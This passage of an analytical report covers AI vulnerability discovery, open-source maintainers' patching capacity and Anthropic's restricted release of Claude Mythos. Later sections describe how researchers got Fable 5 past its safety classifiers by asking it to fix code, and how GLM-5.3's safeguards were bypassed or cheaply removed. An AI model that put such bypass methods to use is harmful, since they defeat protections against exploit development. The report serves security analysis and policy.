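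A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Tim Jarrett of the security company Veracode sensibly told CyberScoop that the tool that checks code should preferably not be the one that wrote it. But FLAWED used two models from different companies, and both missed the kernel bug in about nine cases out of ten because they were given the same faulty official fix for comparison.

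Jarrett also expects that nine times out of ten, a person might only need to confirm that the automatic check went well. That may be enough for simple flaws, but a person who only glances at the judge's verdict on patches like those in FLAWED would let through a third that are wrong.

### How much time AI drafts save

Suppose an AI system drafts every patch and a person reviews each one. If the draft is good, the person uses it, and if not, the person writes the patch by hand. The time saved on each flaw is

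saving = share of good drafts × time to write a patch − time to review a draft

Every AI-drafted patch has to be reviewed, but only the good ones save someone from writing the patch by hand. If writing a patch takes two hours and half the drafts are good, a review has to take less than an hour for the drafts to save time overall.

Pixread's maintainers handle 6 reports a week and spend 5 hours on each. Suppose 2 of those hours go to writing and testing the patch. The table shows how many reports they could handle with AI-drafted patches at success rates of 26% (from FLAWED), 59% (PatchBench's best system) and an optimistic 90%.

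| Share of good drafts | Review takes 30 minutes | Review takes 1 hour | Review takes 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| 59% | 6.9 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| 90% | 8.1 | 7.1 | 5.8 |

With good drafts and quick reviews, the maintainers handle about a third more reports. If a review takes as long as writing the patch, as the FLAWED paper suggests for complex flaws, they lose time even when 90% of the drafts are good. Perfect drafts that nobody had to review would let them handle 10 reports a week, still fewer than the 15 that arrive, because validating each report and releasing its fix would still take three hours.

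An automatic judge can help when few drafts are good. If 26% of drafts are good and each review takes an hour, maintainers lose 29 minutes per report. If a judge with 85% accuracy first removes the drafts it considers bad, people review only a third of them, and maintainers instead save a small amount of time, about 7 minutes per report. This calculation assumes that human reviewers never make mistakes. Letting the system try again after a rejection could save more time, provided the new drafts don't pass just because their errors are harder for the judge to detect.

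The time saved by an AI-written patch also depends on how long a person would take to write it. Stenberg finds that most confirmed flaws in curl are quick to fix, so even a perfect draft saves little time there. At PHP, the hard part was choosing between fixes that each had a drawback. Even if a model had quickly drafted all of them, the security team would still have had to agree on one.

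## OpenAI's Patch the Planet and paid help for maintainers

A project that lacks people to check reports and review patches can seek outside help. OpenAI launched a program to provide it, Patch the Planet, on 22 June 2026. The program sends security engineers to open-source projects to look for flaws, confirm them and write fixes. It is part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cybersecurity effort, which also gives selected defenders access to restricted models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to OpenAI, more than 30 projects, including curl, Go and Python, had signed up by the launch.

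### Who does what

The engineers come from Trail of Bits, a security firm that committed its entire research organisation to the first round, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). Calif, which later found the PHP flaw, searches for more vulnerabilities and helps with triage. HackerOne says in its own *Patch the Planet* that it provides a shared system for receiving, sorting and tracking reports.

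An engineer first asks the maintainers what they need and which parts of the code have had little scrutiny, then spends a week on the project. AI models do much of the searching, but OpenAI acknowledges that they still produce many false positives. An engineer therefore reproduces each suspected flaw, checks that it isn't a duplicate, and reassesses its severity using the project's own documentation before telling the maintainers. Judging severity is the step that takes curl's maintainers so long. The engineers also write patches and tests, though not for every finding.

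The maintainers still have to explain their project, read each patch, decide whether to merge it, and release the new version. They also decide how to handle disclosure. In return they get six months of ChatGPT Pro and credits for running OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's list of benefits doesn't include payment.

Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* collects nine comments from participants. Trail of Bits chose the comments, so they are naturally favourable, but they show what participants valued about the help. One maintainer was glad to hand triage and patch preparation to an engineer who knew cryptography. Another wrote that the patches needed only minor tweaks, whereas other AI-generated reports usually describe the bug correctly but get the project's security model wrong. Several praised the clear reports and working demonstrations, and one of them added that it "will take us a while to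 get through them all".

### Most patches merged, most reports open

Lbath and colleagues report that by November 2026, the program had sent 2,118 reports and maintainers had fixed 506 of the flaws, or 24%. They also report that maintainers merged 69% of the program's patches. This percentage is much higher because it excludes reports without a patch.

Slightly older figures from Trail of Bits, covering 72 codebases, show where the reports were.

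| Stage | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed and reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| No patch yet | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch open, not yet merged | 207 | 10% |
| Patch merged | 472 | 23% |

Engineers had written 679 patches, covering 33% of the reports. Maintainers had merged 472 of those patches, just under 70%, so 23% of the reports had a merged fix.

The 472 merged patches and the 207 open ones add up to 679, so the count includes no refused patches. Either maintainers had refused none, or Trail of Bits removes refused patches from the list. If it does, the merge rate overstates how often maintainers accept patches. Lbath and colleagues cite an older study in which projects accepted 65% of automatic security updates to the outside libraries they use. Those updates are usually much simpler than a patch for a newly found flaw, so a merge rate near 70% is respectable.

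Reports without a patch are by far the largest group, possibly because engineers have little time to write fixes. The program averages about 29 reports per codebase. If one engineer finds, checks and reports that many flaws in a 40-hour week, each flaw gets about 1.4 hours. This is a rough estimate because some projects have had more than one engineer.

Writing more patches would not be enough to clear the backlog, either. If Trail of Bits wrote the 1,376 missing patches, maintainers would have three times as many to review. They might eventually merge 70% of them, but they already had 207 waiting. Maintainers merged about 25 fixes a week in the roughly 20 weeks to early November. At that pace, fixing the 1,612 open reports would take more than a year, even if no new ones arrived.

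GitHub and Microsoft tried sending maintainers fewer reports in a pilot called Codename MDASH. The pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, which is still an average of 16 or 17 per project (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

### Money, credits and people's time

Patch the Planet mainly supplies labour. Other programs offer money or free use of AI models, and most of that goes to organisations that help maintainers.

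One such organisation is Alpha-Omega, a fund at the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects. According to the Linux Foundation, Alpha-Omega has awarded more than 70 grants worth over $20 million to projects, package registries and larger software communities. The average grant is a little under $300,000, enough to employ one or two engineers for a year. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced another $12.5 million from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others, which Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) manage.

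Anthropic donated $4 million in cash when it launched Project Glasswing. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* gives the split as $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The Defender Advantage Fund, which Anthropic announced in August, consists instead of $35 million in credits for using Claude. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the credits will go to organisations that patch open-source software, automate the work in ways other projects can copy, or try to make programs resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to start with a few large pilot grants.

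In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, a shared team for fixing and disclosing flaws in critical open-source software, with companies including Amazon, Google, Citi and both AI laboratories. Poireault reported in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (2026) that each of its more than 20 founding members must pay a fee and contribute between one and ten engineers. Together they would supply at least 20 engineers and possibly 200 or more. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, 200 engineers are worth $40 million annually, considerably more than the cash grants. Within two months, Akrites had received thousands of reports, and its technical head, Christopher Robinson, estimated that 30% were duplicates. Sorting those out centrally saves maintainers from reading the same finding twice.

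Gold Eagle is the US government's counterpart. President Trump ordered its creation in June, and it began work in July as a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can pool vulnerability reports, decide which matter most and coordinate patches. The White House (2026) says Gold Eagle uses existing federal resources, and mentions no money for maintainers.

| Effort | What it supplies | Who receives it |
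|---|---|---|
| Patch the Planet | Engineers' time, ChatGPT Pro, model credits | Selected open-source projects |
| Anthropic's donations | $4 million in cash | Alpha-Omega, OpenSSF and the Apache Software Foundation |
| Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million in Claude credits | Organisations that help maintainers |
| Akrites | Members' engineers and fees, seed money from Alpha-Omega | A shared team that works with maintainers |
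| Gold Eagle | Coordination by existing government bodies | Software projects, vendors and operators of critical infrastructure |

Credits are the least useful of these where people are scarce. In 1Password's tests, each attempt at a patch with Claude cost $2.81 on average. At that price, $35 million would buy more than 12 million attempts, and nobody could review them all. Credits can still help if organisations spend them on filtering reports or testing patches before a maintainer sees them.

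Gold Eagle, by contrast, receives reports through VINCE, a system run by Carnegie Mellon University, whose staff must then handle them. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that the university's coordination centre lacks the funding for enough analysts, and that reports could wait weeks or months. She also said that checking reports and removing duplicates before they reach maintainers would be valuable if the government does it well. Dan Lorenc, who heads the security company Chainguard, considers validation a somewhat outdated concern because users of Mythos and similar models have become much better at it. He thinks the government would be more useful telling people which patches to install. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that CISA intends Gold Eagle to supplement private efforts, not replace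 them.

### How much capacity money can buy

Pixread's volunteers spend 5 hours on each report: 1.5 on validation, 2 on the patch and 1.5 on everything else. If outside engineers took over validation and patch writing, and the maintainers trusted them, reviewing a patch might take an hour, and the project would then spend 2.5 hours on each report. Without that trust, the maintainers would repeat the validation and spend as long studying the patch as they would have spent writing it, so the help would save no time.

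A sponsor could instead pay one of the three to work on Pixread for 40 hours a week, which would double the project's total to 60 hours.

| Help | Project's hours a week | Hours per report | Reports handled a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| Outside engineers whom the maintainers don't trust | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| Outside engineers whom they trust | 30 | 2.5 | 12 |
| One maintainer paid full time | 60 | 5 | 12 |
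| Trusted engineers and a paid maintainer | 60 | 2.5 | 24 |

Only the last arrangement keeps up with 15 reports a week. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how outside help lets the people who can accept a change handle more reports in the same hours, though it can't replace their time.

Projects have good reason to be careful about whom they trust. In 2024, a programmer who had spent more than two years helping the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, turned out to have hidden a backdoor in it. An engineer from a known firm is a much smaller risk, but even an honest outsider may not know why the code is written the way it is. Learning that takes longer than the one week Patch the Planet offers. A reviewer who keeps returning to the same project would help it more than a series of strangers.

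Paying the people who already have that knowledge avoids the problem, and it has worked at curl and PHP. But it depends on finding a maintainer who wants the job. Someone with a permanent position elsewhere may not give it up for a one-year grant, and a person who maintains a library for pleasure may not want to spend 40 hours a week on security reports.

Akrites promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no active maintainer, so its paid engineers can both write and accept fixes. The engineers will first have to learn each abandoned program, and each program's users will have to decide whether to adopt the new version.

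Maintainers' requests, such as curl's request for short reports with a proposed patch, are consistent with this. OpenSSL's team told Infosecurity that its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70, according to Poireault's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). When Akrites launched, Rebecca Rumbul, who runs the Rust Foundation, said that security work had long taken maintainers' goodwill for granted, and she welcomed Akrites's promise of financial and full-time support. Nobody asks for money in the nine comments that Trail of Bits published, but people who have just received free help are unlikely to complain about its terms.

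### Whether paid help makes fixes faster

There is very little evidence on this. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes and 51 public bug reports across 19 projects in the first week. It also reports that the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for sending and answering web requests, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours. That is very fast, but the maintainers wrote the code themselves. Reliable reports from Trail of Bits may have been all the help a capable team needed.

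The PHP fix doesn't settle the question, because full-time paid work on it began only once there were working attacks, which would probably have sped up the fix on their own. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of 21 October says PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release, while OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped with research, technical support and coordination.

The overall numbers don't show an advantage for ready-made patches either. Maintainers had fixed 24% of Patch the Planet's reports, almost the same share as for Anthropic's firm-reviewed reports. The comparison is rough because the projects differ and Anthropic started earlier, which gave maintainers longer to deal with some of its reports. Trail of Bits could get a better comparison by accepting a group of similar applicants and choosing at random which projects to help first. The projects still waiting would show how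 quickly flaws get fixed without the program.

### Who should pay, and for what

Bug bounties reward the person who finds a flaw, while the maintainer who spends a day on it gets nothing. That made sense while discovery was the scarce skill. Lbath and colleagues now advise funders and bounty programs to pay for review, patches and backports more than for further findings, though they note that this is their own untested deduction. Backports may be a good place to start, because copying a known fix to an older version takes less judgement than designing one. Lbath and colleagues also cite an AI agent that produced Linux kernel backports, all of which the maintainers merged.

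Paying for each patch could encourage people to submit many poor ones, as curl's bounty did with bug reports. Paying for each review could encourage reviewers to approve too much. A salary or retainer avoids both problems, but someone has to choose which maintainers should get one. Funders should also keep paying for some vulnerability searches, because attackers will keep searching regardless.

Others would require anyone who reports a flaw to include proof that it is real and a proposed fix. Lbath and colleagues recommend that people who search with AI do this voluntarily. Google's bounty program for open-source software and GitHub's own program already require proof, with no measured effect so far. The rule is fair now that AI has made proofs and fixes easy to produce, and it would stop reports of functions that don't exist. It does less to stop reports of trivial bugs, which also come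 with working proofs, and a proposed fix can be wrong in ways that take a maintainer time to notice.

A strict rule requiring proof would also turn away reports of some serious flaws. When a developer first noticed signs of the PHP flaw, for example, nobody had a working attack for it. A project could answer reports with proof quickly and still accept others into a slower queue.

The third proposal is for companies to pay for the software they use. If 2,000 companies rely on Pixread, $100 a year from each would pay for a maintainer. But every company gets the fix whether it pays or not, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Akrites deals with this by recruiting large members that have a lot to lose. Some companies clearly feel the need, since Chainguard's security chief, Quincy Castro, told Poireault that banks had used AI to find vulnerabilities they were "not equipped to fix".

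A compulsory charge would spread the cost more evenly, but open-source projects don't know who uses their code, and the charge could burden small firms that use many libraries and earn little from them. With voluntary funding, members will want their engineers to work on the software the members themselves depend on. Lightwell, a similar effort by IBM and Red Hat, openly puts the needs of Red Hat's business customers first. Other users benefit only if the fixes also go back to the original projects.

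AI companies could also pay for the work that their reports create. If each of Anthropic's 5,087 reports takes a maintainer five hours, at $100 an hour, the work would cost about $2.5 million, less than the $4 million that Anthropic has donated. But Anthropic gave that money to foundations rather than to the 680 projects that received the reports, and many of those projects' maintainers have other jobs and no spare time for more paid work.

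## Restricted access to Claude Mythos and the time needed to patch

Besides paying for fixes, an AI company can try to allow more time for patching by limiting who may use a model that is good at finding flaws. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and has changed the limits several times since. Less than five months after the launch, anyone could download a Chinese model that was nearly as good at building attacks. By then, large vendors had published thousands of fixes, while open-source maintainers had released about 400 known patches for flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

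### What Anthropic decided, and why

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Main reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview for about 50 organisations | The model's skills would soon spread, and safeguards against misuse were not ready |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview for about 150 more | Rivals would soon match the model, so critical organisations had to prepare |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 for everyone, with security work blocked | New safeguards were strong enough |
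| 21 August | Scans by Mythos 5 for business customers, who cannot use the model directly | Handing out findings is less risky than handing out the model |
| 6 October | Three levels of access for vetted security professionals | Teams could apply for the level that suits their work |
| 30 November | No general release of new frontier models for now | Filters against misuse had to improve |

Anthropic did not tie wider access to the number of flaws that maintainers had patched in any of these announcements. Its main worry in April was that Mythos Preview could build attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote for the company, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, that the model's ability to turn separate flaws into a complete attack was a primary motivation for the restricted release. For example, it combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to let someone with an ordinary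 account take full control of the machine. Anthropic expected such skills to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

In April, Anthropic announced that it was giving partners the model to find and fix flaws, but it left ways of speeding up patching to later recommendations. Most of the support was for running the model. Partners could get up to $100 million in usage credits, and open-source organisations received $4 million in donations. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because the credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value and partners can also use them to write patches.

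By late May, Anthropic was calling verification and patching the bottleneck. In the same update, it said it was keeping the model restricted because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It did not say it was waiting for maintainers to catch up. CyberScoop's report on the June expansion also gave the missing safeguards as the reason for the restriction. It linked the bottleneck instead to a warning from three security organisations that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers using AI.

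Patching capacity did affect the kind of help Anthropic offered. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. It chose the new partners by how much harm an attack on their code could do, and for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Some observers paid more attention to the power that choosing partners gave Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access.

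### A general release with security work blocked

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview for the Glasswing partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for dangerous requests and pass anything related to cybersecurity to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged these safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week earlier, it had written that it did not yet have such safeguards and knew of no other developer that did. It had doubled the staff working on them in the month before the launch. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in a bug bounty had not found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards for a wide range of requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made some progress towards one in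 a short test.

Less than three weeks before the June launch, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported. If Anthropic had been waiting for them to catch up, June would have been far too early.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method was essentially to ask the model to read a program's code and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic found in its tests that several weaker models could identify the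 same flaws.

Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Commerce Secretary had confirmed the change. Other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, waited longer for Mythos 5, although the order did not cover the older Mythos Preview.

The episode made Fable 5 a little less useful for patching, although neither the ban nor its end had anything to do with patching capacity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. A maintainer and an attacker can make the same request in the same words, so any filter strict enough to stop most attackers will also turn away some people who want to write a patch.

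### Findings without the model

In August, Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by controlling what users receive. Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, but they see only the findings and suggested patches and can't give the model other instructions. Anthropic argued that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* repeated this explanation without suggesting another motive.

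The arrangement lets many more companies benefit from the model's searches. It helps them less with fixing the vulnerabilities the model finds, because a person must approve every patch. The arrangement also relies on customers scanning only code they own, since a finding about someone else's program would show them where to attack it.

The October change went further and gave vetted professionals direct access to Mythos 5.1 and other models, with fewer requests blocked. Before that, the program had only one level of access and did not include Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic had already announced on 2 June that it meant to offer Mythos-level skills through the program, so competition may not have prompted the new levels, even though they arrived a week after the company warned about a powerful Chinese model.

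At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on general releases. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues more broadly that AI developers need to slow down enough to steer safely. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026). In September, the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* had argued that risk prevention needed time to keep up with what models can do. Patching software could broadly count as prevention, but the reason given for the release pause was the state of the filters.

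### The argument for a head start

Anthropic has described Project Glasswing as giving defenders "a window of time" to find and fix flaws. As an argument about patching, the case for restricted access depends on four claims:

1. Attackers will soon have models that find and exploit flaws as well as Mythos Preview does.
2. Important software contains many flaws that such models could exploit, and fixing them takes time.
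3. If only trusted defenders can use the model at first, they can search before attackers have one that is equally good.
4. Defenders will fix enough of the dangerous flaws in that time to make a difference.

There is good evidence that important software contains flaws people had missed for years. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Such flaws did little harm while finding them took rare skill, but they become dangerous once many people have a model that can find them.

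Restricting access to a model preserves its developer's existing lead but does little to slow other developers, except by making it harder for them to train their own models on its answers. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without safeguards, defenders would have had no head start. But stricter limits on access could not have made the head start much longer, because it ended when another developer released a comparable model.

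### How long the head start lasted

On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai held back the weights, the files needed to run the model, for two weeks of safety tests with selected security partners. It then released them for anyone to download, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

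Z.ai announced the model 129 days after the launch of Mythos Preview, and it became available for download about 143 days after the launch. The head start is better measured as 143 days, because an attacker who wanted to use the model without supervision had to wait for the download. Some partners had a few weeks more because they had begun using Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that each model made 410 attempts to build a complete exploit for known bugs in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times (12%) and Mythos Preview 56 times (14%). If the attempts were independent, a gap of less than about 4.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance,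 so this result does not show that Mythos Preview was better.

On a second test, which required taking full control of how a program runs, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and the previous Chinese model, GLM-5.2, scored zero. In a separate trial, a researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

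Anthropic's findings about Z.ai's model are plausible, although Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if an unguarded rival seems dangerous. Z.ai advertised the model's hacking skills, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. The model's safeguards give little protection. Simple tricks bypassed them in 64 to 100% of cases in Anthropic's simulated tests, and Vonk estimates that removing them costs about $1,200.

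The Chinese model, GLM-5.3, was available in August 2026, sooner than the earlier trend would have suggested. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and concluded that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. If that trend describes the best closed models, other closed models would have reached the same level around November. Open-weight models usually take longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and another open model performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months before them, a smaller gap than the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. Adding 4 to 7 months to the November estimate puts an open model as good as Mythos Preview between March and June 2027.

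Z.ai's special training may explain part of the difference. Anyone planning the next restricted release should probably not count on even six months, the low end of Anthropic's forecast.

Defenders kept part of their advantage in August because the Glasswing partners had Mythos 5 by then. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, the source of the V8 test, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. These scores are much higher than 12%, probably because they include credit for incomplete exploits. A stronger model lets partners find flaws that attackers with GLM-5.3 would miss, but it also adds to the number of flaws that someone has to fix.

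### Time gained and time needed

The table sets the head start beside the durations that earlier studies and the dashboard imply.

| Period | Days |
|---|---|
| From the launch of Mythos Preview to the download of GLM-5.3 | about 143 |
| Median time for vendors to fix a flaw reported through the Zero Day Initiative | 96 to 119 |
| Installing a given client patch on 90% of a company's computers | may exceed 180 |
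| Clearing the open reports from Anthropic's scans at the recent pace | about 1,374 |

A vendor that learned of a flaw on the first day could typically fix it before attackers had GLM-5.3, but many of its customers would still have been installing the fix months later. Browser users get fixes much sooner because browsers update themselves. Mozilla shipped fixes for 271 Mythos findings in April, so Firefox users got nearly the full benefit of the head start. Bank of America still had contractors working through such flaws in October.

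For open-source projects, the time in the last row is almost ten times the head start. Even the more generous version of that calculation gives a little under two years.

Supporters of restricted access can reply that the total doesn't matter much, because maintainers can fix the worst flaws first. Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. On 22 May, it knew of 1,357 high or critical flaws that it had either reported or confirmed and was waiting to report. Maintainers had patched 75, leaving 1,282. From then until November, maintainers released about 3.2 known patches a day for flaws of all severities. If every one of those patches had gone to a high or critical flaw, clearing the 1,282 would have taken

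1,282 flaws ÷ 3.24 patches a day ≈ 396 days

In the 98 days before the download of GLM-5.3, maintainers could have fixed about 318 of the flaws, or a quarter. The reply is stronger for critical flaws alone. By November, the contract firms had confirmed the model's critical rating for 170 findings, which maintainers could fix in about 52 days at the same pace.

The calculation wrongly treats maintainers as interchangeable. Two hundred projects with one flaw each could all fix theirs in the same fortnight, but a project with five critical flaws can't borrow maintainers from a project with none. The calculation also assumes that the reports go out at once, but Anthropic or a contract firm had yet to report 827 of the severe flaws. A five-month head start is probably long enough to fix the most dangerous flaws in projects with active maintainers if triage is good and reporting is quick, but it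 is clearly too short for the rest.

A delay also helps only if people use it to fix flaws. Two more months would have given Google and Microsoft time for hundreds of additional fixes, but even two more years would not help a library whose only maintainer has stopped reading email. Money spent on fixing therefore makes each month of restriction more useful. At three times the pace of patching, open-source maintainers could have fixed about three quarters of those 1,282 severe flaws by the end of August.

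### Has the danger arrived?

So far, there is little public sign of the wave of attacks that the restriction was meant to prevent. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites Nathan Lambert, who observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert sees this as a reason not to ban open models. VulnCheck found that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. That share has hardly changed, which also suggests that attackers have not yet made full use of the new tools.

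The low number could mean that defenders had more time than Anthropic thought and that the restriction was less necessary, though a month is short and victims rarely know which model an attacker used. It may also mean that the head start worked, at least for the large vendors. Mosk found no sign that attackers were using the additional flaws that the Glasswing firms published, which fits either explanation.

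A different objection is that Mythos Preview was never as special as the restriction implied. In *Mythos*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, O'Connor and Roccia argued that people could already do much of what it did with other models and a good workflow. Epoch AI's review supports them on finding flaws, since it could not establish how much better Mythos Preview was at this in practice. Anthropic also wrote in May that many public models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities. But the evidence is against O'Connor and Roccia on exploiting flaws. Epoch AI considered Mythos Preview's improvement there real, and Opus 4.6 scored zero on the test where Mythos Preview scored 6%.

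If public models already found many of the same flaws, attackers could have been listing them since before April. The restriction would then give defenders a head start only by withholding the ability to turn those flaws into attacks. That still protects people, because a list of suspected bugs is of limited use to a criminal who can't exploit any of them.

### Those left without access

The restriction also kept the model from people who could have used it to fix vulnerabilities. Z.ai made this its main argument for releasing GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company wanted open-source developers and smaller security teams to have advanced defensive tools, and thought a few closed-model companies should not control them. Z.ai was promoting its own product, but the complaint is fair. A volunteer who maintained a widely used library in April could apply to Anthropic for access or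 wait for a vulnerability report.

How much the excluded maintainers lost depends on whether they needed help finding flaws or handling reports. curl's maintainers had more reports than they could handle, so a better tool for finding flaws would have made their queue longer. The maintainers of a small project that had never been scanned would have learned something from a scan, and could have checked new code before releasing it. Many Glasswing partners also use Mythos Preview to write patches, which excluded maintainers could not do.

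Exploit building, the skill that Anthropic most wanted to withhold, also helps maintainers. OpenSSL engineers could verify a report immediately when it came with a working exploit, and at PHP, working attacks ended months of hesitation over a fix. Through contract firms and product scans, Anthropic can provide maintainers with working exploits without giving them access to the model. But Anthropic and its contractors then decide which projects receive them and how quickly.

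Giving the model to every maintainer who asked would have been risky, because an attacker can claim to maintain a project or win the real maintainer's trust, as happened at XZ Utils. Vetting people properly takes staff time, and it would take a great deal to vet the hundreds of thousands of organisations that Anthropic says will eventually need access. The October program, which has three access levels, is an attempt to do this. It came six months after the first release and more than a month after GLM-5.3 became available to anyone without vetting.

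Fable 5's filters have a similar drawback. A determined user, whether a researcher or a criminal, can switch to another model in minutes, as Madhavapeddy did when Fable refused, but a bank or hospital limited to approved models may be unable to switch.

### What happens if the findings leak

Searching for vulnerabilities before attackers do also creates a list of known, unpatched flaws. An attacker might then only need to steal that list instead of finding each flaw.

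Anthropic publishes only hashes of its findings until disclosure, and it requires new Glasswing partners to meet security standards. But details also pass through contract firms, maintainers' inboxes and the systems of about 200 partner organisations. To illustrate with an invented figure, if each of 200 organisations independently had a 1% chance of leaking its findings in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 87%. A leak from one partner would expose mainly that partner's own software. A leak from Anthropic would be much worse, because Anthropic holds thousands of open reports about software that others depend on. Such leaks can easily happen by accident, as when Calif mistakenly published a video in the PHP case.

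The head start provided by restricted access to Claude Mythos has produced 38,000 candidate findings and 629 patches. The patches have made some software safer, but the list of unpatched findings is a very attractive target for thieves, and it stays valuable for longer when fixes are slow. This is an argument for matching the pace of scanning to the pace of repair, as several maintainers asked Anthropic to do with its reports.

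However, leaving flaws undiscovered is only safe if nobody else looks for them. Anyone with GLM-5.3 can now search the same open-source code, so stealing a secret list of flaws gives a thief less of an advantage than it would have in April. Keeping a finding secret also protects users less as more comparable models appear. Both points favour telling maintainers early, even when they can't fix the flaw immediately, because they may at least be able to switch off the affected feature or warn users.

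### Withholding the findings in cryptography

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI applied stricter secrecy to weaknesses their AI models had found in cryptography, the mathematical methods that protect messages and payments. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

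In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies announced no pause and wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. But they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and sent the findings to whoever could fix the software. In the cryptography case, the companies are restricting the findings as well. This lowers the risk of a leak, but it also prevents most cryptographers from checking the results or working on a response. Similarly, only a handful of people knew about PHP's flaw, and they could not agree on a fix.

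The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). GLM-5.3 matched a restricted model at exploiting known browser bugs in under five months, which gives her warning some support. Breaking cryptography is a different skill, however, so this result is little evidence of how soon a rival will manage it.
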